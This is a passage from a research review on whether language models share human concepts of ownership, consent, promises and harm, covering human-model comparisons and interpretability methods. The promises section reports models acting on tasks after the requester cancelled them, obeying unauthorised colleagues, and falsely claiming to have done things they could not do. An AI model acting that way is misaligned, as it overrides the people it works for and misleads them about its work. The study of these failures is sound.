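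Like English and Italian lawyers, learners from the two villages might agree on what an owner may do but disagree about who the owner is. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that brains and models encode meaning partly independently of language. It suggests that cultures may converge on concepts such as "parent" because many of them have similar family structures.

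Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) did not find that people agree more about natural concepts than about social ones. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, they asked 125 people to define nine concepts in their own words and used a language model to measure how similar the definitions were. "Game" and "plant" both scored 0.79 out of 1, "chess" scored 0.82 and "rose" 0.85. This is slight evidence, since the study had only three concepts of each type. People also rarely have a stake in what counts as chess, as they do in what counts as consent.

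### Wrong concepts, wrong values

If a machine's concepts differ from a person's, it can misjudge what the person wants. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a system watches what someone does and infers which rewards would make those actions sensible. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

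Rane and colleagues' remedy is to infer two things at once: the person's rewards R, and T̃, the person's own picture of what each action leads to. If ζ is the path that the observer sees, then

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

The standard method instead assumes that the person's picture matches T, the way the world really works. Rane and colleagues give a limit on how much difference this can make to the value of the plan that the system learns:

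difference ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here Rmax is the largest reward and γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The last term measures the largest difference between T and T̃ in what an action leads to. It reaches its maximum, 2, when Alice is certain that an open door is locked. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is then 180, although no two plans can differ in value by more than 10. So the formula shows that the possible error grows with the difference between T and T̃, but not that a large error will occur.

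Their simulations show that it can. The mazes contained openings that looked like wall squares. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred a pink goal but didn't know about the openings, and reached it in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method correctly identified pink.

When 100 people watched the same paths, 70% got the hard case right, and at least 98% got each of the three easier cases right. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and at 0.76 with the standard one, though each correlation rests on only four cases. The instructions had mentioned that walkers might overlook the openings, so the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's picture of the world once they know it may differ from their own. It doesn't show that they would do so unprompted.

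A system can make the same mistake about ownership. Suppose Ana is saving up for a bicycle, and every morning she walks past Ben's unlocked one and takes the bus. A system with no concept of ownership would assume she could have taken Ben's bicycle and infer that she likes buses. It might then recommend a season ticket. A system that had learned possession instead of ownership would also get this wrong, because nobody is holding the bicycle when she passes.

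### Evidence from trained models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their main test uses photographs with captions. For each photograph, they find the ten others that a vision model represents as most similar. They then find the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to the photograph's own caption, and count how many belong to the same ten photographs. With 1,000 pairs, about 1% would match by chance. They found that more capable models had more matches.

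Later work has narrowed the claim and then disputed how far to narrow it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. For example, a model with more layers offers more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is higher by chance. They shuffled the pairings to measure how high the scores could get by chance, then corrected for it. After the correction, scores from measures that compare all the items at once mostly stopped rising with model size. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

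*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement goes beyond neighbours. It links all the items in each model into a tree with the shortest possible total length, and finds that models increasingly share the same links. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the earlier finding. It also shows that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend, so it remains open whether models converge on a larger scale.

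Some of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design rather than from discovering the structure of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models with random parameters resembled one another more than trained models did, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts from the same topic clustered together in three of four models, but that synonyms with dissimilar wording did so in only one. This pattern looks more like shared statistics about which words occur together than a shared grasp of meaning.

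*SharedSAE* (2026) offers more support for this view. It trained one set of features for four language models at once, and a single label fitted all four models for 88 of the 90 features examined. Strengthening a feature pushed every model towards the same concept. The models still differed in part in what they computed with the features, so two models could share a feature for theft but use it to produce different conclusions.

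Hardly any of this evidence concerns social kinds. A photograph of Ana on a bicycle doesn't show who owns it, and a caption seldom mentions the owner. Agreement about neighbours is also too coarse a test. Models agree less as the collection of items grows, and Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the ten nearest items being closer together, which requires finer distinctions. "Ana took the bicycle before Ben said she could" and the same sentence with "after" would probably be neighbours in any model, so two models could agree perfectly about neighbours even if neither represented permission.

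*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) comes closest to testing this view on institutional material. It used 26 factors that legal experts had defined for trade secret disputes, such as whether someone had agreed not to disclose the information. Classifiers could detect all 26 from the activations of each of three models. The three models therefore carry information about the same legally relevant facts, but they may organise it differently. An agreement not to disclose is also only one of the facts that a person's legal position depends on.

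Findings on morality, including harm, are mixed. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn to separate kinds of moral concern, such as harm and disloyalty, much as people do. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a moral questionnaire and found that they relied on different concerns from one another and from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grew with capability. Both results could be right, because two models can distinguish harm from disloyalty in the same way and still rank them differently.

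Agreement between today's models would be weak evidence that a concept is natural, because they learn from much of the same text. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) suggests that this partly explains why models' descriptions of abstract concepts resemble each other more than they resemble people's. A better test would be to train one model only on English text and another only on Italian text, then compare the internal states that track owners. If Wentworth is right, those states should play the same role in both models, even though the models would disagree about who owns a bicycle that Ana bought from a thief. The test would need many such cases, because two models that had both learned possession instead of ownership would also agree with each other.

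## Do models judge ownership, consent, promises and harm as people do?

Comparing models with people can expose mistakes that the models share with one another, such as treating a thief as the owner of what he stole. For decades, psychologists and legal scholars have collected people's judgments about disputed cases, and researchers can give models the same cases. The drawback is that a model's training data may include descriptions of the original experiment.

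### Ownership

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, wrote 42 short stories in which two to four parties have a claim to the same thing, such as a lost dog, a newborn calf or a social media account. They asked 108 adults in China and 24 model configurations, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to divide 100 points among the parties according to how strongly the thing belonged to each. The instructions asked for intuitive rather than legal judgments. Each configuration answered every question five times.

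Xiao and colleagues compare two answers by counting the points one respondent would have to move to match the other. If one person gives two parties 80 and 20 points and another gives them 60 and 40, the first would have to move 20 points out of 100, so their similarity is 0.80. The average similarity was 0.700 between two people and 0.698 between a person and a model, so by this measure models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Two models agreed much more closely, at 0.829.

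The match between 0.700 and 0.698 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose half a town thinks a bicycle belongs entirely to Ana and the other half thinks it belongs entirely to Ben. Two random residents will agree completely half the time and otherwise not at all, so their average similarity is 0.5. A model that always splits ownership 50–50 will also have a similarity of 0.5 with every resident, although nobody shares its opinion.

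The models leaned towards compromise more than people did. Xiao and colleagues measured how evenly each answer divided the points, from 0 if one party got everything to 1 if all got the same. The models averaged 0.79 and people 0.51, which for two parties means splits of about 76–24 and 89–11. People's answers formed separate camps in 14 of the 42 stories, and in 11 of those the models' answers formed a single group. In one story, about a tent that a couple had shared, one camp gave the partner who had bought it about half the points and the other gave that partner all of them. The models typically gave that partner 70 points.

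In another story, A gives B a bundle of wild grass to make whatever B likes. B spends a long time weaving it into an intricate rabbit, without pay, and they haven't discussed who will keep it. People and models both said the rabbit belongs mostly to B, typically giving B 90 and 80 points respectively. Related stories replace the grass with iron for a sword or gold for a necklace. The maker's average share was 43 points lower for gold than for grass among people, but only 21 points lower among models. Models seem to give the value of the material less weight than people do, although the stories also differ in other ways, such as the kind of work the maker does.

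People and models disagreed about who had the better claim to a cottage. A inherits the remote cottage and keeps the documents. B believes it is abandoned, moves in, and for many years lives there, repairs it and pays for its upkeep. The neighbours gradually come to regard B as the owner. People typically gave A 89 points, while models typically gave A 45. Xiao and colleagues also compared stories in which others did or did not recognise the later holder as the owner. Among models, the later holder's share was 16 points higher with recognition, while among people it was 4 points lower.

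This looks like the mistake of treating whoever people call the owner as the owner, which Barry Smith warns against with his case of the forgotten owner. But the models may instead have applied a real condition for ownership that the participants had no reason to consider. In England and many other countries, someone who openly occupies land for long enough can acquire title to it, whereas mainland China has no such rule, and the story doesn't name a country. Setting the story first in Leeds and then in Chengdu would help to separate the two explanations.

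Having a Chinese developer does not by itself seem to bring a model's answers much closer to the participants' answers. Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came closest across all the stories, but other Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, were only slightly closer than average.

The models also gave some credit for almost acquiring something. In one story, A digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before A can pick it up. B, who knows nothing of this, finds it nearby. People's typical answer was all 100 points for B. The models formed two groups, with typical answers of 40 and 70 points for B. Ownership is supposed to settle questions like who may take the amber home, and dividing the points doesn't do that, though it may summarize the competing claims fairly.

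### Consent

The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers asked people about a customer who buys something only to earn reward points for a trip. He doesn't care what the item is, because he plans to give it to charity. In one version, the clerk tells him the item is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the item correctly but falsely says the customer will receive the points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to him, but they also said he had consented more in that version.

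Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment with eight models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He told the models to play 202 invented people, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat. Each session included only one version of the story, so the model couldn't compare the two and guess what he hoped to find. Seven of the eight models rated consent higher when the lie was about the points, and seven rated that lie as mattering more. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

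| | Lie about the item | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered: people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| How much the lie mattered: models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Whether he consented: people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Whether he consented: models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People seem to ask whether the customer agreed to buy this thing, and to treat the points as a side issue even though the points are all he wants. Arbel contrasts this with the standard legal view that a lie about anything material to the decision defeats consent. He argues that a model reciting the law would have shown the opposite pattern, and that the models must therefore have learned the folk view from how people talk.

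The law is less uniform than this argument requires. The American *Restatement of Torts*, which Arbel cites, makes consent ineffective if it rests on a lie about the essential character of the conduct. Lawyers have also long distinguished lies about what someone is signing from lies about why he should sign it. A model could have learned the pattern from these distinctions.

The models matched people only in which of the two cases they rated higher. When the clerk lied about the points, people leaned towards saying that the customer had consented, but the models' average was well on the side of no consent, closer to the standard legal view than to the public's. The difference between the models' two ratings was also a third the size of the difference between people's. Arbel speculates that companies train models to be cautious about consent, which could lower their ratings.

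The original study could well have been in the training data, since Sommers published it in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2020, years before these models came out. Showing each session only one version doesn't solve this, because a model that was trained on the story might also have learned the published result. Arbel acknowledges that he can't completely rule this out. Simple copying is unlikely, because it would probably have produced ratings closer to the published ones, but the models could have learned the study's conclusion without its numbers. The agreement of seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their training data overlap.

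A new story with the same structure would be a better test. Suppose Ben buys a boxed kettle for a colleague he barely knows, only because the shop advertises free parking with any purchase. In one version the box contains a toaster, and in the other there is no free parking. If people and models both saw more consent in the second version, the models' agreement with people would be less likely to come from memory of Sommers's customer.

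Small changes to published cases have exposed failures in older models. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that ratings from four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, agreed with people's on 30 moral scenarios from an earlier study, but much less after a few words were changed. For example, people rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about the same. Current models are far more capable and may well rate the two differently, but the result is still a good reason to reword published cases before relying on them.

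### Promises

Few studies give people and models the same cases about promises. Most recent work instead compares models' behavior to a rule the researchers consider correct.

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify who may cancel a promise. In a simulated office chat, Alice asks an AI assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant says it will. Later, someone tells it not to book the room. Under the researchers' rule, only Alice, someone she names or someone whom company policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise, and rank makes no difference. If the instruction comes from her colleague Bob, who lacks this authority, the assistant should ask Alice or keep its promise.

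Without a written policy, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague like Bob cancelled it directly, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89%. Smaller models more often made the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it, sometimes after replying that it understood. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models usually obeyed the colleague.

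The two mistakes had different remedies. Wei and colleagues added a short statement that a promise belongs to the person who received it and that only they, or someone they name, can release it. With the statement, Qwen3.8-27B wrongly dropped promises in 37% of runs, down from 64%. These figures cover hints and automated messages as well as direct cancellations. The statement did not help Qwen3.5-9B, which kept acting on cancelled promises. That model improved when the researchers also gave it a running record of whom it owed the promise to and whether that person had released it. A model can therefore know who can release a promise but lose track of whether that person has released it, or the reverse.

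These results don't show that models disagree with people, because the researchers' rule may be stricter than office custom. If Bob is organising the meeting, many people would think he is allowed to cancel the room booking, and a human assistant might do as he asks. Giving the same chats to office workers would show how many of the models' mistakes people also make.

A promise can also be defective from the start because the speaker has no means of keeping it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". In one setting, the models had no tools and could not act until the user wrote again. Four small open-weight models promised something impossible, or falsely reported having done it, in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, though it also judged its own replies. Telling the small models about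 their limits cut their failures nearly in half, so part of the problem was a lack of information about their own situation, not about promises.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models broke public promises in 56.6% of scenarios. The scenarios come from games in which players announce a move and then choose one privately. In a fishing game, for instance, a player may announce a catch of two fish and then take five. But the researchers assigned the announcements, which were not binding. On Scanlon's account, a player who never chose to assure anyone has not made a promise. The figure is therefore better evidence of how models respond to incentives than of whether they understand promising.

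### Harm

Some studies of harm do include human judgments, but they cover few cases. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared people and models on 20 moral scenarios, then added details to see how much their answers changed. One scenario concerned banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When told that a ban would prevent harm, people changed their answers moderately, while some models reversed theirs completely. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" was enough to reverse the answers of models in the GPT-4 and Claude series. These models evidently responded to the harm, but gave it more weight than people did.

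Reasoning can push a model the other way. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used 264 scenarios in which following a rule would hurt somebody. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect people in 54% of cases when it answered immediately, but in only 25% after reasoning. The only human reviewer, the paper's author, chose to protect people in nine of the ten scenarios he checked. One person's answers can't represent public opinion, and someone who follows a rule may still recognise that it causes harm. Still, the result suggests that a model's answers about harm can depend heavily on whether it reasons first.

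Arbel also repeated, with AI models, Christopher Jaeger's study of who people blame for accidents. People read about accidents that somebody could have prevented by taking a precaution. On a 21-point scale, they judged that person about 5 points more negligent if 90% of people took the precaution than if 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1 point, which could have been chance. Here too, models were closer to people in how they ranked the factors than in how much weight they gave them. Common practice changed the models' ratings by 9.7 points, and cost changed them by 4.4. American courts have long treated common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but not as the final test.

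However, a model could agree with people about negligence and still be poor at recognising who has been hurt, or how badly. If Ana's brakes fail and she rides into Ben, common practice affects how much people blame her, but not how badly he is hurt.

### What comes to mind and what models can rate

Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked what properties, situations or associations each word suggested. Psychologists had already run the same task with people. The researchers sorted the responses into four categories: things one can perceive or do, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and word associations. For "justice", a courtroom might fall into the first category and anger at a cheat into the second.

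The researchers calculated what share of the responses to each word fell into each category, then measured the correlation between the models' shares and people's across 293 words. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the best score was 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people.

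Sorting such responses takes judgment, and the researchers used another language model for most of the sorting. When they sorted a sample by hand, the correlations changed by only about 0.01 on average, so the use of a model can't explain the gap. The gap was smaller for concrete words, which scored between 0.36 and 0.53 in the second experiment. Those scores are well above most of the scores for abstract words, but still far below the human figure.

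Models did much better when the researchers asked them about specific dimensions. On a scale from 1 to 7, people and models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to each of 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion or morality. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a human limit of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human limit when rating but only 32% when listing. The models apparently had much of the information but didn't use it as people do when the task didn't ask for it specifically.

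Chlapanis and colleagues looked for this information inside two versions of Google's Gemma 3, using sparse autoencoders. They picked out features that became active when the model was about to produce a particular type of noun, such as a social one, and measured those features just before the model listed a word's properties. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, and sometimes tracked them better than the model's own ratings did. Features for space, quantity and time correlated less strongly. Choosing the best match from many candidates can exaggerate such correlations, and the study tested only one model family.

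They also tested whether the features could affect what the smaller model wrote by holding one feature at a high value while the model listed properties, an intervention known as steering. Steering with the social feature increased social properties by 14.7%, and steering with the inner-state feature increased inner-state properties by 9.4%. This shows that the features can influence the output in the expected direction, but not how much the model normally relies on them, because forcing a feature to a high value overrides the model's normal processing. Some of the features also responded to words outside their category.

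Neither task requires a model to apply a concept to a case. Two people can agree about who owns a car even if one associates ownership with pride in a first car and the other with paperwork. Relying on word associations might be harmless for "owner", if most of that concept consists of its relations to words such as "sell" and "steal". Relying on them is more worrying for consent, because whether a frightened person was free to refuse depends partly on what fear does to people. A model that rarely connects an abstract word with feelings unless asked might miss that Ben said yes because he was afraid.

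### When most people are mistaken

If people are wrong about an institutional status, such as whether a contract term is binding, agreement with them is a poor test of a model's judgment. In the last experiment that Arbel repeated, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a consumer has seen a flyer and heard a spoken assurance that there will be no fee, but the fine print authorises a charge of $2.99 each time the company processes a payment. People without legal training thought the charge was unfair but expected a court to enforce it, and they saw it as more binding than people with legal training did.

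When playing ordinary people, all eight models rated enforcement by a court highest, the consumer's consent lower and the fairness of the charge lowest. Their average rating for enforcement did not differ significantly from the public's. According to Arbel, ordinary people think deceitful charges like this are more binding than they are, although he notes that some courts might not consider this one deceptive.

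Whether a model should reproduce this mistake depends on its task. A regulator who wants to know how the public will read a contract needs a model that predicts the mistake. But a consumer who asks whether she has to pay needs to know what a court would decide, and the public's answer might cost her money. A capable model could predict what most people think and then explain why they are wrong. If researchers ask a model only for the public's view, they can't tell whether it would also explain the mistake.

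People's opinions determine some statuses. If a group of friends all treat Sally as the boss, a model would be wrong to deny that she is. Ownership of a cottage usually depends on documents and legal rules, so a survey of 108 people can show how they understand ownership but not who owns the cottage. Xiao and colleagues accordingly told their participants that there were no standard answers. A model could also be wrong about harm while agreeing with everyone, for example if they all believed that a medicine was safe while it was slowly damaging their livers.

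## Do internal measurements find the kind or its usual wording?

A model's activations carry information about both the words it has just read and what those words imply. A classifier trained on these activations to detect theft might therefore be detecting the usual vocabulary of theft.

### Probes, scores and directions

Real activations are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To see how the calculations work, suppose a model had only two, and write h for the pair. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total z into a probability p:

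z = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for stories in which Ana had permission to take the bicycle and close to 0 for the others. Suppose training gives w = (1, 1) and b = −5. A story with activations (4, 5) then has z = 4 + 5 − 5 = 4, so p is 0.98. A story with activations (1, 1) has z = 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, so p is 0.05.

Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a random story with permission gets a higher score than a random story without it:

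AUC = P(score of a positive case > score of a negative case)

Suppose three stories that include permission score 0.98, 0.90 and 0.40, and two that don't score 0.60 and 0.05. There are six ways to pair a story that includes permission with one that doesn't, and the story with permission scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would average 0.5. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so researchers don't have to choose a cut-off score, and it doesn't matter if one group is much larger than the other.

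Researchers can also look for a direction in the activations without training a classifier. They run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (average of A − average of B) / (length of that difference)

If the stories with permission average (4, 5) and those without it average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A new story's position along this direction is its projection, v·h, where h is the story's activations. For activations of (2, 3), the projection is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6. The two averages have projections of 6.4 and 1.4, so the new story is slightly closer to the stories without permission.

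Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 2, the activations (2, 3) become (3.2, 4.6), and the projection rises from 3.6 to 5.6. If the model now answers that Ana had permission, we know that moving its activations in this direction can change its answer. But v reflects every average difference between the two sets of prompts. If people in the stories with permission also spoke more politely, v would partly reflect politeness.

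### Twenty-six facts about trade secrets

The largest test on legal material is *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, in which Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley looked for 26 factors in trade secret disputes. Each factor is a type of fact that helps one side without deciding the case. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed an employee for the information, and weaker if the plaintiff took no security measures.

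Zhang and Ashley had a language model write about 7,000 short passages that each expressed a factor, and another 900 that expressed none. Two other models checked the labels, and a blind human check matched the labels in 217 of 220 cases. Zhang and Ashley then trained probes on about half of the passages and tested them on the rest, using three models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model. They reported the best of three layers for each factor, which can raise the scores slightly.

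They also tested sparse autoencoders, which had between 16,384 and 65,536 features. A classifier that used only the best feature for each factor had an average AUC of about 0.95 in all three models. The average rose to about 0.99 with the five best features, but was between 0.53 and 0.58 with five random ones. The high scores therefore came from a few particular features.

But a classifier that saw only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each passage was also nearly perfect. Repeated phrases may explain this. Three of the four sample passages that illustrate a lack of security measures contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls", so a program could find those three by searching for the phrase, without any information about trade secrets. The same procedure produced the training and test passages, so phrases like this can appear in both. The probes also used activations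 averaged over a whole passage, so every word affected their input.

The models may well have represented the factors and not just the wording, but a test that can be passed using only a list of words can't show whether they did.

In the single-feature results, one feature was sometimes the best predictor of two different factors. The list of factors includes both whether a product could be reverse-engineered, meaning that someone could work out how it was made by examining it, and whether the defendant did reverse-engineer it. Suppose Ana's company sells a bicycle lock whose design any locksmith could work out by taking it apart, but Ben copies the design from stolen drawings. The design could be reverse-engineered, but Ben didn't do that. A court would need to distinguish these two facts, but in the smallest Qwen model the same feature was the best predictor of both. The other two models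 had different best features for these factors, but in each model one feature was the best predictor both that information was available from public sources and that the plaintiff had disclosed it in a public forum.

A classifier can confuse two factors and still have a high AUC. To detect passages saying that someone did reverse-engineer a product, a classifier had to rank them above roughly 3,800 others. If the factors were about equally common, only about 3.5% of those others said that someone could have done so. A classifier that ranked that 3.5% at random against the passages it was meant to detect, and made no other mistakes, would still have an AUC of about 0.98. The best single feature in the smallest model scored 0.951, so it may not have separated the two factors at all. The probes on full activations scored at least 0.998, so they must have separated the factors in most cases,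 though they may have relied only on words such as "could" and "did".

Zhang and Ashley ask for passages that change the legal facts but keep similar wording. For example, someone other than the plaintiff could take the security measures, or a restriction on access could have no legal significance. The text would still mention the passwords and locked cabinets, but the factor would be absent. They also want to match the length of the passages, use more varied wording and test the same classifiers on full court opinions, where several factors occur together and the parties dispute the facts. They propose suppressing or amplifying individual features to test whether a model's output depends on them, which their experiment did not do.

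### What controls can rule out

A probe has thousands of weights to adjust in its own training, so it may also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, for instance by tossing a coin once for "bicycle" and once for "lock", and train a probe to predict these labels from activations. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

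Researchers then subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real one. If a probe identifies nouns with 97% accuracy and predicts the coin tosses with 60%, the 37-point difference suggests that the activations make nouns easy to find. If it predicts the coin tosses with 92% accuracy, the difference is only 5 points, and the probe may have relied more on memorization to identify nouns.

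For labels that apply to whole passages, a common test is the permutation test, which checks whether the probe does better with the real labels than with shuffled ones. This can be too lenient. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) used a probe to look for the content of requests written in various encodings. The probe passed a permutation test for fourteen encodings. Only two remained when it instead had to beat its score on text that was impossible to decode.

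Neither check would have settled the question about trade secrets, because the wording of those passages was connected to their labels. A probe that relied on wording would have done well with the real labels and badly with shuffled ones. It is more useful to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words. If the probe gets cases right that this classifier gets wrong, it may be detecting a representation of the legal fact or a more complicated surface cue, such as word order. Minimal pairs can help distinguish the two.

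### Communal and independent people

Ceresa and Ceresa argue that models represent institutional concepts only faintly. To test this, they looked for four things they consider necessary to understand an act as part of an institution: the role someone occupies, the responsibility that comes with it, the person's relationship to others, and the institution's purpose. They represented each by a pair of contrasting words, such as "communal" and "independent" for role.

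The researchers wrote 100 everyday situations, such as a child falling over in a park, and gave each to the model twice, telling it once to pretend to be "a communal person" and once "an independent person". They then found the direction that best captured the differences between the two sets of activations. They also gave the model 35 dilemmas that contained neither "communal" nor "independent", such as what to do about a promise you may be unable to keep, and measured where its activations fell along that direction.

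On their scale, 0 is the "independent" end and 1 is the "communal" end. They don't state how they calculated it, but a formula that fits their description is

score = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

where s is the projection of a dilemma, s₀ is the typical projection of the "independent" prompts and s₁ is that of the "communal" prompts. Suppose s₀ is 2 and s₁ is 12. A dilemma with a projection of 7 is halfway between them and scores 0.5, while one with a projection of 1.5 scores −0.05. Nothing forces the dilemmas to fall between the two ends, so scores can also exceed 1, as one did at 1.034. A score below zero doesn't mean that a concept is missing, just as a temperature of −5°C doesn't mean that there is no heat.

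The table gives the results for Llama 2, the model studied in most detail. In the first column, each of the four has its own contrasting word, and in the second the contrasting word is always "independent".

| | Own contrasting word | "Independent" |
|---|---|---|
| Role ("communal") | 0.082 ("individual") | −0.047 |
| Purpose ("collaborative") | 0.562 ("administrative") | 0.146 |
| Responsibility ("obligated") | 0.673 ("procedural") | 0.219 |
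| Relationship ("accountable") | 0.954 ("autonomous") | 0.810 |

Honesty scored 0.707 by the same method. The role score was also close to zero in the other two models, Mistral and Llama 3. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers have trained honesty into their models but neglected civic concepts, and that models therefore treat people mainly as separate individuals.

However, the scores depend heavily on the contrasting word. The score for responsibility falls from 0.673 to 0.219 when "independent" replaces "procedural". "Civic" scored 0.202 against "independent" but 0.746 against "detached", higher than the score for honesty. The contrasting word for honesty was "untruthful". Developers have an obvious reason to train a model not to be untruthful but no similar reason to train it not to be independent, so the difference between 0.707 and −0.047 may reflect the choice of opposites as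 much as any neglect of civic concepts.

The method also measures which way a model leans by default, and a model can lean one way while representing both options. The direction correctly distinguished the two kinds of prompt in all 20 pairs that the researchers had set aside for testing, so the model carried information about whether it was supposed to be communal or independent. The score shows only which of the two it was closer to when the prompt mentioned neither. A model that leans towards independence could still know institutional rules, such as which sentences a judge may impose.

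Being communal is also a trait, whereas a role such as judge is a status that carries deontic powers, such as rights and duties. Ceresa and Ceresa kept institutional and workplace vocabulary out of the situations, so the experiment contains no judges or anyone else with authority. It can't show whether a model distinguishes a judge who sentences a defendant from an actor who says the same words. They acknowledge that they measured the models' internal structure and not what the models can do.

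The format of the prompts may also have affected the scores. The prompts that set the direction began by telling the model to pretend to be someone, while the dilemmas had no such instruction and ended with "What do you do?" This difference alone could have moved the activations along the direction, which would shift every score. The role scores varied little between dilemmas (standard deviation about 0.035), even though the dilemmas ranged from broken promises to the division of scarce resources. Either a stable default or an effect of the format could explain this. Telling the model to pretend to be "a person" responding to each dilemma would help to distinguish the two explanations.

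### Harm among other moral concerns

Harm is not an institutional concept, but research on it has used more varied tests. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into five foundations: care (which includes concern about harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers took about 200 one-sentence scenarios and subtracted average activations as described above. In the main comparison, the other prompts described breaches of social convention that were odd or rude but not immoral.

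They then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven models trained only to predict text, each of the five directions separated the relevant posts from the comparison group. The difference in average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, even 0.71 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.69.

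The Reddit score is far below the scores for trade secrets, but it is better evidence in one respect. People wrote the Reddit posts for their own purposes, whereas the trade secret passages came from the same procedure as the probes' training passages. A direction that captured only the style of the scenarios would probably not have worked on Reddit. The direction could still have captured vocabulary, since both the scenarios and the posts mention hitting and crying. The researchers checked that their scenarios were similar in length and that the moral ones were not all more negative in tone, but neither check would detect a difference in vocabulary.

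Sparse autoencoders divided the care direction further. In one version of Llama 3.1, some features were active in passages about physical suffering and others in passages about emotional distress. Both are harms, so a model that represented harm in general would also need a state that covers both. The care direction could be that state, though it may reflect talk about suffering more than judgments about who is worse off.

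Steering changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved roughly in proportion to how much of the direction the researchers added. In the four models with suitable autoencoders, the ten features closest to a direction usually had a larger effect than the direction itself. The questionnaire measures how much people endorse each concern, so a direction could raise a model's answers by making it give more weight to suffering, without helping it recognise that someone in a story had come to harm.

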